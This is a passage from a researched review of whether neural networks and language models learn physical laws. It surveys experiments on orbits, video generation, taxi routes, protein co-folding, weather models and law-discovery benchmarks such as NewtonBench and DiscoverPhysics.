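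Duthé and colleagues also found that attention can make up for missing parts of the state. They simulated two masses joined by springs, whose state consists of two positions and two velocities. The network saw only past positions of one mass, and it could predict the motion from four of them but not from three. They also tested the Van der Pol oscillator, a system that settles into a repeating cycle and passes through most positions twice per cycle, once in each direction. The output of the attention step differed between the two passes, so the feedforward layer could distinguish them. When they also supplied the velocity, attention gave no advantage over an ordinary feedforward network. In these experiments, attention helps recover the state, and the feedforward layer then applies a rule to it. The researchers did not identify a formula for that rule.

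### Why the methods differ

The number of possible inputs does not explain the difference between modular addition and Llama3-8B's arithmetic. Numbers from 0 to 300 give 90,601 possible additions, only about seven times as many as the 12,769 pairs in modular addition. Both tasks also have a short algorithm, which for ordinary addition is the column-by-column method children learn.

It matters more whether the network can carry out the algorithm given its inputs and layers. The rotation method needs only a few multiplications and sums, which fit in one layer. Column addition needs separate digits, but Llama3-8B receives 182 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with a token for each digit might give different results. In Othello, the obvious algorithm has more steps than the network has layers.

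The training also differed. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same 3,800 sums thousands of times, with no other task and with weight decay constantly pushing it towards a solution with smaller weights. A language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else in its text. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps and found that the rules developed gradually, with no sign of another algorithm replacing them. But the model got only 30 per cent of additions right at the end of training, so this result provides little evidence about what happens when a network masters the task.

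Part of the difference may come from how the researchers analysed their networks. Nanda and colleagues analysed theirs in terms of frequencies. If they had listed the neurons one at a time, they would have found hundreds that respond to various repeating patterns of numbers, and these might have looked like a collection of heuristics.

### When many rules cover every case

The 1,036 Othello patterns are the short rule written out in full. A row of eight squares has 42 ways to choose a starting square and an end square with at least one square between them. The eight rows and eight columns give 672 patterns, and the diagonals give another 364. A network that detected every pattern would always give the same result as the rule on this board. One commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that such a collection might count as an algorithm carried out in parallel, provided a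 short description can generate all its parts.

The two kinds of network would differ if the board or the rules changed. On a ten-by-ten board, the short rule gives 2,256 patterns, and a network with separate detectors would lack 1,220 of them. If a new version of the game required a move to capture at least two tiles in a line, that would rule out 336 of the original patterns. A network with one shared component for the length of a line could learn this change from a few examples, but a network with separate detectors might need examples of most of the 336. Vafa and colleagues gave the orbital network a similar problem when they fine-tuned it on a small number of forces.

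By this standard, an exact algorithm can also be narrow. The modular addition network gives the right answer for every pair of numbers it can receive, but its angles are all multiples of 1/113 of a turn, so it would have to learn new angles to add with P = 127.

A list of rules cannot give the exact gravitational force at every distance, because distance is continuous. It could still cover the training range finely enough to predict the right token every time. But if the star's mass doubles, the force doubles at every distance. In Newton's formula this changes one number, whereas a network with a separate rule for each range of distances would have to change every rule.

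## Tests outside the training conditions

Researchers can test whether a network has learned the law of gravity by doubling a star's mass in the test data. The law stays the same but the orbits change, so a network that has learned the law should predict the new orbits, and one that relies on patterns from its training orbits should get them wrong. Tests like this need only a network's inputs and outputs, so researchers can run them on almost any model.

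The significance of a good result depends on how the test case differs from the training data. For a network trained on stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, as in the original orbital experiment, a star of 2.37 solar masses absent from the training data is a new value within the range. The network could handle it by interpolating between its answers for 2.3 and 2.4. If the data included heavy stars and elongated orbits but never both at once, an elongated orbit around a heavy star is a new combination of familiar features. A star of 10 solar masses is outside the range, with training cases on only one side of it.

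### Rolling balls and falling objects

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran all three kinds of test on diffusion models that generate video by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. Each training video showed a simulated ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying sideways and falling. The model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and generated a video of 32 frames. A program then measured the balls' speeds from the pixels and compared them with the simulator's.

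For rolling balls within the training range, the smallest network had an average speed error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 videos. Most speeds in these experiments were between 1 and 4. A network with 14 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as many videos, had an error of 0.012. Measuring the true videos in the same way gives an error of 0.010, so hardly any error was left to remove.

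Outside the range, the larger network's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error inside the range. More training data did not reliably reduce the error. A medium-sized network's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. An even larger network did no better.

The network failed to extend one of the simplest possible laws of motion, in which the ball repeats its last displacement at every step. Accumulated error probably doesn't explain the failure, because the network generates all the frames together instead of feeding each one back in as input for the next. The form of the input may matter more. The rule is a linear function of the ball's coordinates, and simple networks extrapolate linear functions well, but this network worked on compressed images and first had to extract something like coordinates from them.

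The results were more encouraging for new combinations of objects. Each video showed a red ball and four other objects falling and hitting one another. The four objects came from eight types, such as jars, bars and balls, which gives 70 possible groups. Kang and colleagues trained their largest network on 6, 30 or 60 of these groups, with 100,000 videos of each, and kept 10 groups for testing. People judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

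| Groups in training | Implausible videos, familiar groups | Implausible videos, new groups |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Network size also affected the results. A network with about a fifth as many parameters, trained on 60 groups, produced implausible videos for 24 per cent of the new-group tests.

The first row is the most informative for physics. The six groups included examples of every pair of object types interacting. If the network had learned how two objects interact and applied that to every pair in a scene, new groups should have caused little trouble. But the network needed many more groups before most of its videos looked right.

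Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of videos matters more than their number. Their experiment does not cleanly separate the two, because both rose tenfold together. But the network did well on familiar groups even when it had trained on only six, which suggests that more videos of those six would have added little.

### Copying the nearest training case

A network's predictions within the training range are reliable only if the training cases are close enough together. When Kang and colleagues trained a network on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, it predicted that balls starting at speeds between those ranges would speed up or slow down towards one of them. When the gap was narrower, the network got most of the speeds within it right. For collisions, they arranged the possible speeds of the two balls in a grid and left square blocks of it out of the training data. The network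 did well on blocks surrounded by training cases and badly on blocks at the edge of the grid.

Kang and colleagues interpret this as copying, in which the network finds a similar training video and imitates it. In one experiment they trained on speeds of 2.5 to 4 and tested on speeds of 1 to 2.5, and the slow balls sped up. When they added mirror images of the training videos, so that balls also rolled from right to left, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the first frames. They suggest that the network had matched it to a reversed video. That would be a poor match by velocity, since a ball moving right at 1 is much closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. If the network does copy, its measure of similarity must involve something besides velocity.

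"How Far Is Video Generation from World Model: A Physical Law Perspective" tested which properties networks use to match a new object to their training examples. When networks trained on red balls and blue squares were given a blue ball, they generated video in which it turned into a blue square. The same kind of switch happened in all 1,400 tests. Comparing properties in pairs showed that colour guided the match most strongly, followed by size, speed and shape.

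As in the earlier example of stars and moons, the training data fit two rules equally well. In this case, the rules were "objects keep their shape" and "blue things are square". The changing speeds are stronger evidence that the model didn't learn a law, because the ball kept its speed in every training video.

### Video generators in 2026

Later work indicates that the problem persists. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites Kang and colleagues and a 2026 evaluation as evidence that larger diffusion models still fail to extrapolate basic mechanics. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly concludes that objects in videos from current generators generally fall and collide as they should, but that the models do not enforce physical laws.

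*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that whether a scene was physically plausible could be clearly decoded from video models' internal states, even when the videos they generated broke the same physical laws. As noted earlier, a network may not use a quantity that can be decoded from it, so a bad video does not show that the network lacks information about the physics.

Realistic videos can also mislead about what a model has learned. Commercial generators work from a written prompt, and *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if the prompt mentions a falling apple, the video may show the apple falling because of the text. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their models only video frames.

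Part of the failure may also come from generating all the frames at once. *ViDecide* (2026) reports tests of video models on puzzles larger than any in training. In Sokoban, for example, where a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, training used up to three boxes and the tests used four or five. Models that generated all frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generated one frame at a time, each based on the frames before it, solved 32 to 51 per cent, and further training raised this to 38 to 74 per cent.

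This is progress on rules, but not on physics. A puzzle with five boxes uses the same local moves as one with three, so solving it is more like handling a new combination of familiar moves than handling a speed outside the training range.

### Taxi routes with detours

A year before the orbital experiment, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to predict the next direction in taxi journeys through Manhattan. Each journey was a sequence containing a start, a destination and a direction for each street taken. The street map is a kind of law for these journeys because it determines every possible route. The transformers did not receive the map directly, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

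On ordinary journeys, between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid for new pairs of start and destination. A network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with a random legal direction and letting the network continue from there. The probability of a replacement was the same at each step, and a legal route to the destination always remained. The table shows the percentage of routes that stayed valid.

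| Probability of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

At a detour rate of 1 per cent, only about a third of journeys would contain a detour, because the shortest routes in training average about 38 directions. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, so a single forced turn was apparently enough to invalidate most journeys that had one.

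The second network passed because it was trained on random routes, where any legal turn can follow any other and detours are not unusual. The network also had 39 times as many training tokens and 17 times as many parameters, so the comparison does not show how much each difference helped.

A different test suggests that even this network had not learned a consistent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. Vafa and colleagues scored how well the networks' continuations agreed in such cases, with 1 as a perfect score. The network trained on random routes scored 0.50 and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-route network's routes contained streets whose directions didn't match their labels or that would have needed flyovers.

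Later studies attribute some of these errors to other causes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that a network may produce an impossible street because it cannot plan a long enough route, so its experiments used only journeys that required planning no further ahead than those in training. It also reports that networks with more layers did substantially better, as one would expect if tracking a position takes many sequential steps.

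*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines the detour failures in more detail. In its test, three out of four moves were forced, and each forced move was the legal one the network rated least likely. The network stopped at the destination on 63.6 per cent of 10,000 rides and made an illegal move on 25.6 per cent. Failures were associated with a weak or noisy signal for the current position, and editing that signal helped the network recover. Forced moves did not weaken the signal noticeably more than the network's own choices did. For this network at least, many failures seem to occur because it gradually loses track of its position, even though it has learned much of the map.

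### Proteins with their binding sites destroyed

Scientific models already in use can face the same kind of test. Proteins are folded chains of amino acids, and many drugs work by settling into a pocket on a protein, called a binding site. Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule attached to it. AlphaFold 3, a well-known example from Google DeepMind, placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in about 81 per cent of cases on a standard test. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.)

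In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins so that the molecules they normally bind should no longer fit. They began with the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all eleven amino acids that touch the ATP in three different ways and gave the altered proteins to four co-folding models. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay in place.

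| Replacement for the eleven amino acids | Probability of binding in the simulations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 0.42 |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0.00 |
| Amino acids with the most different size and polarity | 0.00 |

After the change to glycine, all four models left the ATP where it had been. Masters and colleagues count this as a failure, but their own simulations suggest that the ATP might well have stayed there. The other two changes give much better evidence of failure. Two models still put the ATP entirely inside a pocket full of phenylalanine, and some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

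The researchers then applied the same changes to 285 protein complexes, using AlphaFold 3 alone. Of its high-confidence predictions, 78 per cent were correct before the changes. Afterwards, between 42 and 52 per cent still had the molecule in its original position.

Changing the molecule instead of the protein gave more mixed results. When the researchers added methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its binding to the protein, AlphaFold 3 moved it out of the binding pocket gradually. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first methyl group, and Masters and colleagues praise this as the expected response. But in their simulations, glucose with one methyl group still had an 81 per cent chance of staying bound, which fell to 6 per cent only with the second. Chai-1 therefore predicted the direction of the effect correctly but overestimated how much the first methyl group would weaken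 binding.

Masters and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures based on the models' input rather than on physics. Most of these models receive both the protein and a set of related proteins that a search program has found in a database. Changing eleven amino acids in a long chain probably doesn't change the search results, so a large part of the input still describes a working binding site. This explanation is only partial, because the input also includes the altered chain, and the changes would affect the predictions of a model that computed forces between atoms. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

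### Weather models trained without the strongest storms

In the tests so far, the researchers changed the questions. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues changed the training data instead in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). This gives much better control over what is new to the model. They used FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and then repeats the step. It is usually trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015.

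The researchers removed every record in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data, because stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. A control dataset was the same reduced size but kept all the strong storms. The researchers trained five copies of the model on each dataset and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

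For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the copies trained on full or randomly reduced data reached a pressure below 970 hPa. The copies trained without strong storms never forecast a pressure below 980 hPa within five days. Across all 20 storms, their forecasts only slightly exceeded the strongest intensity in their training data. These copies predicted global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms as well as the others did, so the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

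Accumulated error can't be the main cause here. When the researchers started the forecasts from storms already stronger than any in training, the networks predicted that the storms would weaken, just when the real ones were growing. This looks similar to the result with the slow balls that sped up, since the forecasts also moved back towards the training range.

Sun and colleagues also removed the strong storms from just one ocean, either the Atlantic or the western Pacific. The networks still predicted that storms in that ocean would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, the forecasts matched those of the fully trained network for 3 of 13 storms. The input implicitly reveals the location, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. The partial transfer between oceans means that the networks had learned something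 about strong storms in general. Of the three kinds of test, a strong Atlantic storm is a new combination for a network that has seen strong storms only in other oceans, whereas any strong storm is outside the range for a network trained without them.

The data without strong tropical storms still contained plenty of storms at higher latitudes with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. They draw their energy from a different source than tropical storms do and have a different pattern of winds.

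The researchers then checked a physical law directly. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure in a cyclone nearly balances the outward effects of the rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the strength of gravity, and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. For example, a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre, at a latitude of 20 degrees, requires the surface to rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. The weather records used for training obey this balance, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The fully trained network forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, but it obeyed the balance no better than the one trained without strong storms.

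### Record weather in 2026

Sun and colleagues expected their result to apply to other AI weather models. Evidence from 2026 at first seemed to support this. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models predict record-breaking heat, cold and wind less well than physics-based models do.

Several studies from October 2026 dispute this for newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that such models beat the leading European physics-based system on extreme heat, including record heat, in every region they examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports the same for most of the weather variables it covers. Wessel and colleagues argue that many earlier failures came from comparing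 single forecasts that estimate different quantities. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a record 42 degrees and a 70 per cent chance of 36. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, 37.8, and so miss the record even if it estimates both probabilities correctly.

Results for cyclones are mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three of the newer models on 178 storms. The best of them, FGN, predicted storm positions better than the European system for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they compared in 2025. But FGN and GenCast, another of the three, underestimated the strongest winds, while reproducing much of the relation between wind and pressure.

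The result of the experiment with missing storms still stands, because the newer models trained on data that included strong cyclones, and a local record is often an ordinary value somewhere else. FourCastNet could transfer some of what it had learned between oceans, so we should expect good models to handle many local records. Testing whether the newer models can forecast storms stronger than any they trained on would require retraining them without the strongest storms in their data.

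### The matching test for orbits

Orbits would suit such tests well because the experimenter controls the training data completely and can compute the right answer with a simulator. The simulations Liu and colleagues used, with GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2, are a convenient starting point.

The first test is an escape orbit. At distance 1, no planet in the training data moves faster than about 1.22. A planet launched from there at 1.5, as in the earlier worked example, never returns. The training data include that distance and, for planets close to the sun, speeds up to 4.2, but not this combination of distance and speed. After about 18 steps the planet passes 3.6, the greatest distance in the training data. The steps before and after that point are worth scoring separately, because a network with a good local approximation of the sun's pull should pass the first part and might fail the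 second. Qin ran a test of this kind on a network built around the principle of least action and saw roughly this pattern.

The second test changes the central mass. GM has to vary in training, and the network needs either GM as an input or enough past positions to infer it. The time step must stay the same as in training, because a planet around a star four times as heavy can follow the same curve at twice the speed. If the experimenter also halved the time step, the network would receive exactly the coordinates it had trained on.

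The third test, which adds another body, best separates Newton's law from Kepler's ellipse. It needs new training data because the planets in the original simulations did not attract one another. Adding one that does would change the law rather than test whether the network had learned it. A fairer design would train the network on planets near a single attracting body, with that body's position and mass as inputs, and then test it with two such bodies at once.

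| Test | Kepler's ellipse | Local approximation of the pull | Inverse-square formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape orbit at familiar distances | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Escape orbit beyond them | Fails | Likely to fail | Passes |
| Star heavier than any in training | Passes if it includes the third law | Likely to fail | Passes |
| Second attracting body | Fails | Passes if it adds the pulls | Passes if it adds the pulls |

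The escape test is the one weak spot in the table. Ellipses and hyperbolas belong to the same family of curves, so a network that had learned a formula for the whole family could pass the test without using a force.

Of these three tests, only Qin's comes from the orbital experiments described so far. The original transformer and its successors predicted motion for bound orbits. Internò and colleagues went outside the training range to test how well a probe could read the force, not whether the network could predict the motion.

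In all three tests, the network should predict one step at a time from true positions as well as generate whole paths. If it were tested only on whole paths, a network with a nearly correct law could fail because small errors grow along the path, and with a third body they can grow very fast.

Another version would hide the third body and require the network to report when it starts to disturb a planet. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar task in a set of 43 small grid worlds. A person or an AI model explores a world freely, then has to report when its rules change. The 517 people tested did much better than five leading AI models of the time. In the orbit version, a network that had learned Kepler's ellipse could detect the disturbance when the planet left its curve, but to locate the hidden body it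 would need to have learned how force depends on distance.

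## Language models asked to work out a physical law

Language models can state Newton's law of gravitation because the formula appears many times in their training text. Recognising that a column of unlabelled numbers follows the law is harder, because the question doesn't include the law's name. Inferring an unfamiliar law from data is a third ability, which requires more than recall. A test that uses ordinary gravity can show whether a model recalls and recognises the law, but not whether it could have inferred it. Researchers therefore have to test inference with invented laws that don't appear in textbooks.

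### Ten forces without a label

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test in 2025, alongside their work on the orbital transformer, of whether language models could recognize a physical law from data. They used OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are reasoning models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They could not fine-tune these commercial models, so they put the data in the prompt.

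Each prompt covered one of five simulated solar systems. It listed 450 positions of a planet and gave an "outcome" for 10 of them, chosen at random. The model had to supply the outcomes for the rest. The prompt stated that the planet orbited a sun at the origin, but not that the outcomes were the magnitudes of the gravitational force.

The paper prints part of one prompt, which includes two of the ten outcomes. Multiplying each outcome by the square of the distance from the sun gives nearly the same number in both cases.

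| Position (AU) | r² | Outcome | Outcome × r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−26.06, −7.01) | 728.26 | 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0212 |
| (−26.04, −7.08) | 728.21 | 2.9093 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0212 |

Under an inverse-square law, this number is G times the two masses, so it stays constant along the path. At the last position in the prompt, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.0212 / 656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. As in the earlier test of force magnitudes, one known outcome is enough to calculate all the others.

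However, these two outcomes are not enough to identify the inverse-square law, because the distance hardly changes between them. Several other rules fit both outcomes to within 0.06 per cent but give different answers for the last position.

| Rule | Outcome at the last position |
|---|---|
| Constant | 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Proportional to 1/r | 3.06 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Proportional to 1/r³ | 3.40 × 10⁻⁵ |

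Taken literally, the two points fit 1/r¹⁵ best, because the outcome rises by 0.057 per cent while the distance, calculated from the printed coordinates, falls by only 0.004 per cent. Rounding the coordinates to two decimal places could explain the mismatch. Someone who prefers 1/r² on this evidence is relying on what they already know about gravity. Outcomes from later in the path would distinguish the rules, since between the first of these points and the last position the force grows by 11 per cent under 1/r² but only 5 per cent under 1/r.

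The models' predictions were mostly poor. Symbolic regression on those predictions gave simpler formulas than it had for the orbital transformer, though Vafa and colleagues note that the smaller number of solar systems might explain this.

The failure is odd because a model could do well on the printed example without using any law. The force in that example changes slowly and smoothly, so drawing straight lines between the ten known outcomes would give good estimates for most of the others. Even repeating 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ every time would be wrong by only about 10 per cent at the end.

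The form of the answer may have contributed to the models' poor results. Each model had to write out all 450 values, including the ten it already had. With the inverse-square law, that means squaring, adding and dividing hundreds of times. A short program would do this instantly, but the paper does not mention any use of code. It also does not reproduce the models' reasoning, so readers cannot tell whether a model missed the law or recognised it and then took shortcuts with the arithmetic. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether even these three models could recognise the law, and newer models have since replaced them.

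### Altered laws

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested inference with altered versions of familiar laws, so a model that answered with the textbook formula would always be wrong. They changed the operators or exponents in 12 laws, including those for gravitation, the refraction of light and radioactive decay, to produce 108 altered laws. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance or depend on the sum of the masses. They adjusted the units of the constants to keep each altered law dimensionally consistent.

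The model learns about an altered law by running experiments. In the simplest gravitation tasks, it chooses two masses and a distance, and a simulator returns the force. Suppose that it first sets all three to 1. Doubling the distance and then doubling one mass would separate these candidates:

| Candidate law | Force after doubling the distance | Force after doubling one mass |
|---|---|---|
| m₁m₂ / r² | 1/4 as strong | 2 times as strong |
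| m₁m₂ / r³ | 1/8 as strong | 2 times as strong |
| (m₁ + m₂) / r² | 1/4 as strong | 1.5 times as strong |

The models that received the 450 positions had no such choice, and the orbital transformer did not either.

In harder tasks, the simulator embeds the law in a larger system. The model might see only how a body moves and have to work out the force using other equations supplied in the prompt. Each law appears in three systems of increasing complexity, which makes 324 tasks. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the right form, whatever the values of its constants.

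In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues later ran the same benchmark on three smaller models. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas for some of the models in the two studies. The easiest tasks combine a slightly altered law with direct measurements, and the hardest combine a heavily altered law with a complex system.

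| Model | Tested in | All tasks | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 5.8 | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 43.4 | 88.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 65.4 | 96.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 75.9 | 90.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2026 | 37.7 | 78.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2026 | 46.6 | 86.1 | 3.7 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 2026 | 66.5 | 94.4 | 12.5 |

GPT-4.1, the only model in the table that does not reason at length before answering, did far worse than the others. GPT-5 could clearly infer laws it had not read about, since it found three quarters of them. Yu and colleagues used a different set-up and did not test the largest models, so the 2026 scores do not show a decline.

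Recall can still help with these tasks. An easy law is only one or two changes away from the textbook formula, so a model can start with that formula and try small variations. The hard laws are three to six changes away, but GPT-5 did nearly as well on them as on the easy ones when it could measure the target quantity directly (87.5 against 90.3 per cent). This suggests that much of the difficulty for GPT-5 came from having to work through a complex system.

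Other benchmarks limit the role of recall in different ways:

- LLM-SRBench (2025) supplies tables of data instead of experiments. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, 111 of its problems are known laws rewritten in another form and 128 are synthetic equations. They report evidence that models can solve the rewritten problems by remembering the original law.
- *PhysGym* (2025) has 97 problems and varies how much the wording of each reveals about the physics. Researchers can therefore measure how much a model depends on such hints.
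- Koblischke, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Gravity-Bench-v1*, simulate two bodies in orbit, sometimes under altered physics, and limit how many observations a model can make. According to *MaD Physics* (2026), the model answers with a number or with true or false, so it does not have to submit a law.
- *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses one room with ordinary physics and 14 scenes that each change one law. The ordinary room is a useful control, because a model that only recalls physics should do well there and badly in the other scenes.

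### Code and noisy measurements

Access to code should help if tedious arithmetic was the main obstacle in the 2025 orbital test. In NewtonBench, it helped only the weaker models. GPT-4.1's score rose from 5.8 to 18.9 per cent with code, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50.6 to 40.9 per cent. GPT-5's score fell from 75.9 to 73.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 used code more for basic calculations, while GPT-5-mini used it more for fitting formulas to data. They suggest that stronger models find a formula that fits fairly well, then refine it instead of looking for a better one. In support, they counted words in the models' reasoning and found that expressions such as "what if" became rarer relative to ones such as "verify" once Gemini 2.5 Flash could use code. They treat this evidence as only suggestive. The evidence also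 does not mean that code would have been harmful in the orbital test, where a model that had recognised the law needed only to apply it.

Measurement noise caused a similar problem. Even a noise level of 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16 per cent, and more noise reduced it further. The numerical error of its formulas stayed fairly stable, however, because the model submitted more formulas that had the wrong form but predicted the data about as well. This would be expected if several formulas fit noisy data almost equally well.

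### Worlds with hidden parts

NewtonBench specifies the relevant variables for the model, and *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes it as a test of finding the law once those variables are known. Newton also had to decide that masses and distances were the quantities to use.

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) left more of this work to the models. They built 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In some, the force weakens with an unusual power of the distance or changes with time. Others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension. The model releases test particles, receives slightly noisy records of their paths and can use a program to fit the constants in a candidate law. At the end, it submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts motion.

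To pass a world, the model must write a program that predicts new paths with a mean squared error below 10 per cent of their variance. It must also give an explanation that scores at least 0.9 out of 1 on an expert-written rubric. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Passed at least once in five | Explanation score | Prediction error |
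|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shows how quickly results from older models go out of date. Wiemann and colleagues ran both leading models at their default reasoning settings and regard the scores as lower bounds.

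GPT-5.5's prediction error was a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's, but it passed fewer worlds. Its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on one kind of law early and then adjusting its constants. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on both measures as the number of rounds rose to 16. A Claude model graded the explanations, which could have favoured Claude Opus 4.7, although it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher when there were fewer rounds.

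The researchers also tried choosing the particles' starting positions at random. Both leading models did worse than when they chose the positions themselves, so part of their success came from designing informative experiments. The open models did about equally well either way. When the leading models failed, it was mainly because they had experimented too little. In one world the force varied with time, and a model missed this because it had not measured at enough different moments.

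Yu and colleagues found another case in which prediction and explanation came apart. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a tool called EpiCompass, which keeps a record of the model's hypotheses and the evidence for and against each. On DiscoverPhysics, the tool cut the prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, but the average explanation score fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506. The share of worlds passed in one attempt still rose, from 6.1 to 15.2 per cent. (Their percentages suggest that they used only the 11 public worlds, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table.)

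### From fitting data to choosing hypotheses

A system that writes down a law avoids one difficulty with the orbital transformer, because researchers can read the formula and apply it to a heavier star or a second attracting body without retraining the system.

Many formulas can fit the same data, and the system has to choose among them. In symbolic regression, this choice depends on the inputs, the permitted operations and a preference for short expressions. The search that recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions would have failed if one of the masses had been missing from its inputs. In a world with an invisible particle, someone has to think of the particle before they can supply its position as an input.

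A language model can draw on a much wider range of hypotheses because its training text contains so much physics. This helps when the true law resembles a known one. With the ten unlabelled forces, for example, remembering the inverse-square law would have made up for the lack of informative data. But in an altered world, the same knowledge can keep a model from trying the right hypothesis.

Recorded errors suggest that choosing which kind of law to consider is now a large part of the difficulty. According to Wiemann and colleagues, GPT-5.5 failed mostly because it did not consider the right kind. They also cite a 2026 study by Ríos-García and colleagues of how models reason in eight scientific fields. The models ignored evidence in 68 per cent of cases and revised a belief after evidence against it in only 26 per cent.

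Yu and colleagues tried to improve the model's choice of hypothesis directly, with a tool called EpiCompass. Each time the model proposes a hypothesis, EpiCompass has it generate four candidates and compare them with all the results so far. It also has the model update its confidence in earlier hypotheses and check its final answer against the whole record. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this raised the NewtonBench score from 46.6 to 60.9 per cent. When the researchers removed the tool's parts one after another, the score fell most, by almost 7 points, when they removed the comparison of candidates. However, they removed that part last, and a different order might have given a different result.

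The tool helped models revise their beliefs more than it helped them explore new possibilities. In Yu and colleagues' analysis, failures to revise a belief despite recognised conflicts fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent of attempts, while failures to explore enough possibilities fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent. Better record-keeping does not necessarily help a model think of the right hypothesis.

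Explicit reasoning turns much of the problem into one of choosing hypotheses, which is easier to work on. Two written hypotheses can be compared, and a system that chooses its own experiments can look for a case where their predictions differ. If every hypothesis fails, the failure at least shows that something is missing. A network trained only to predict recorded orbits cannot collect the new observation needed to distinguish a rule for tracing ellipses from a law of force.

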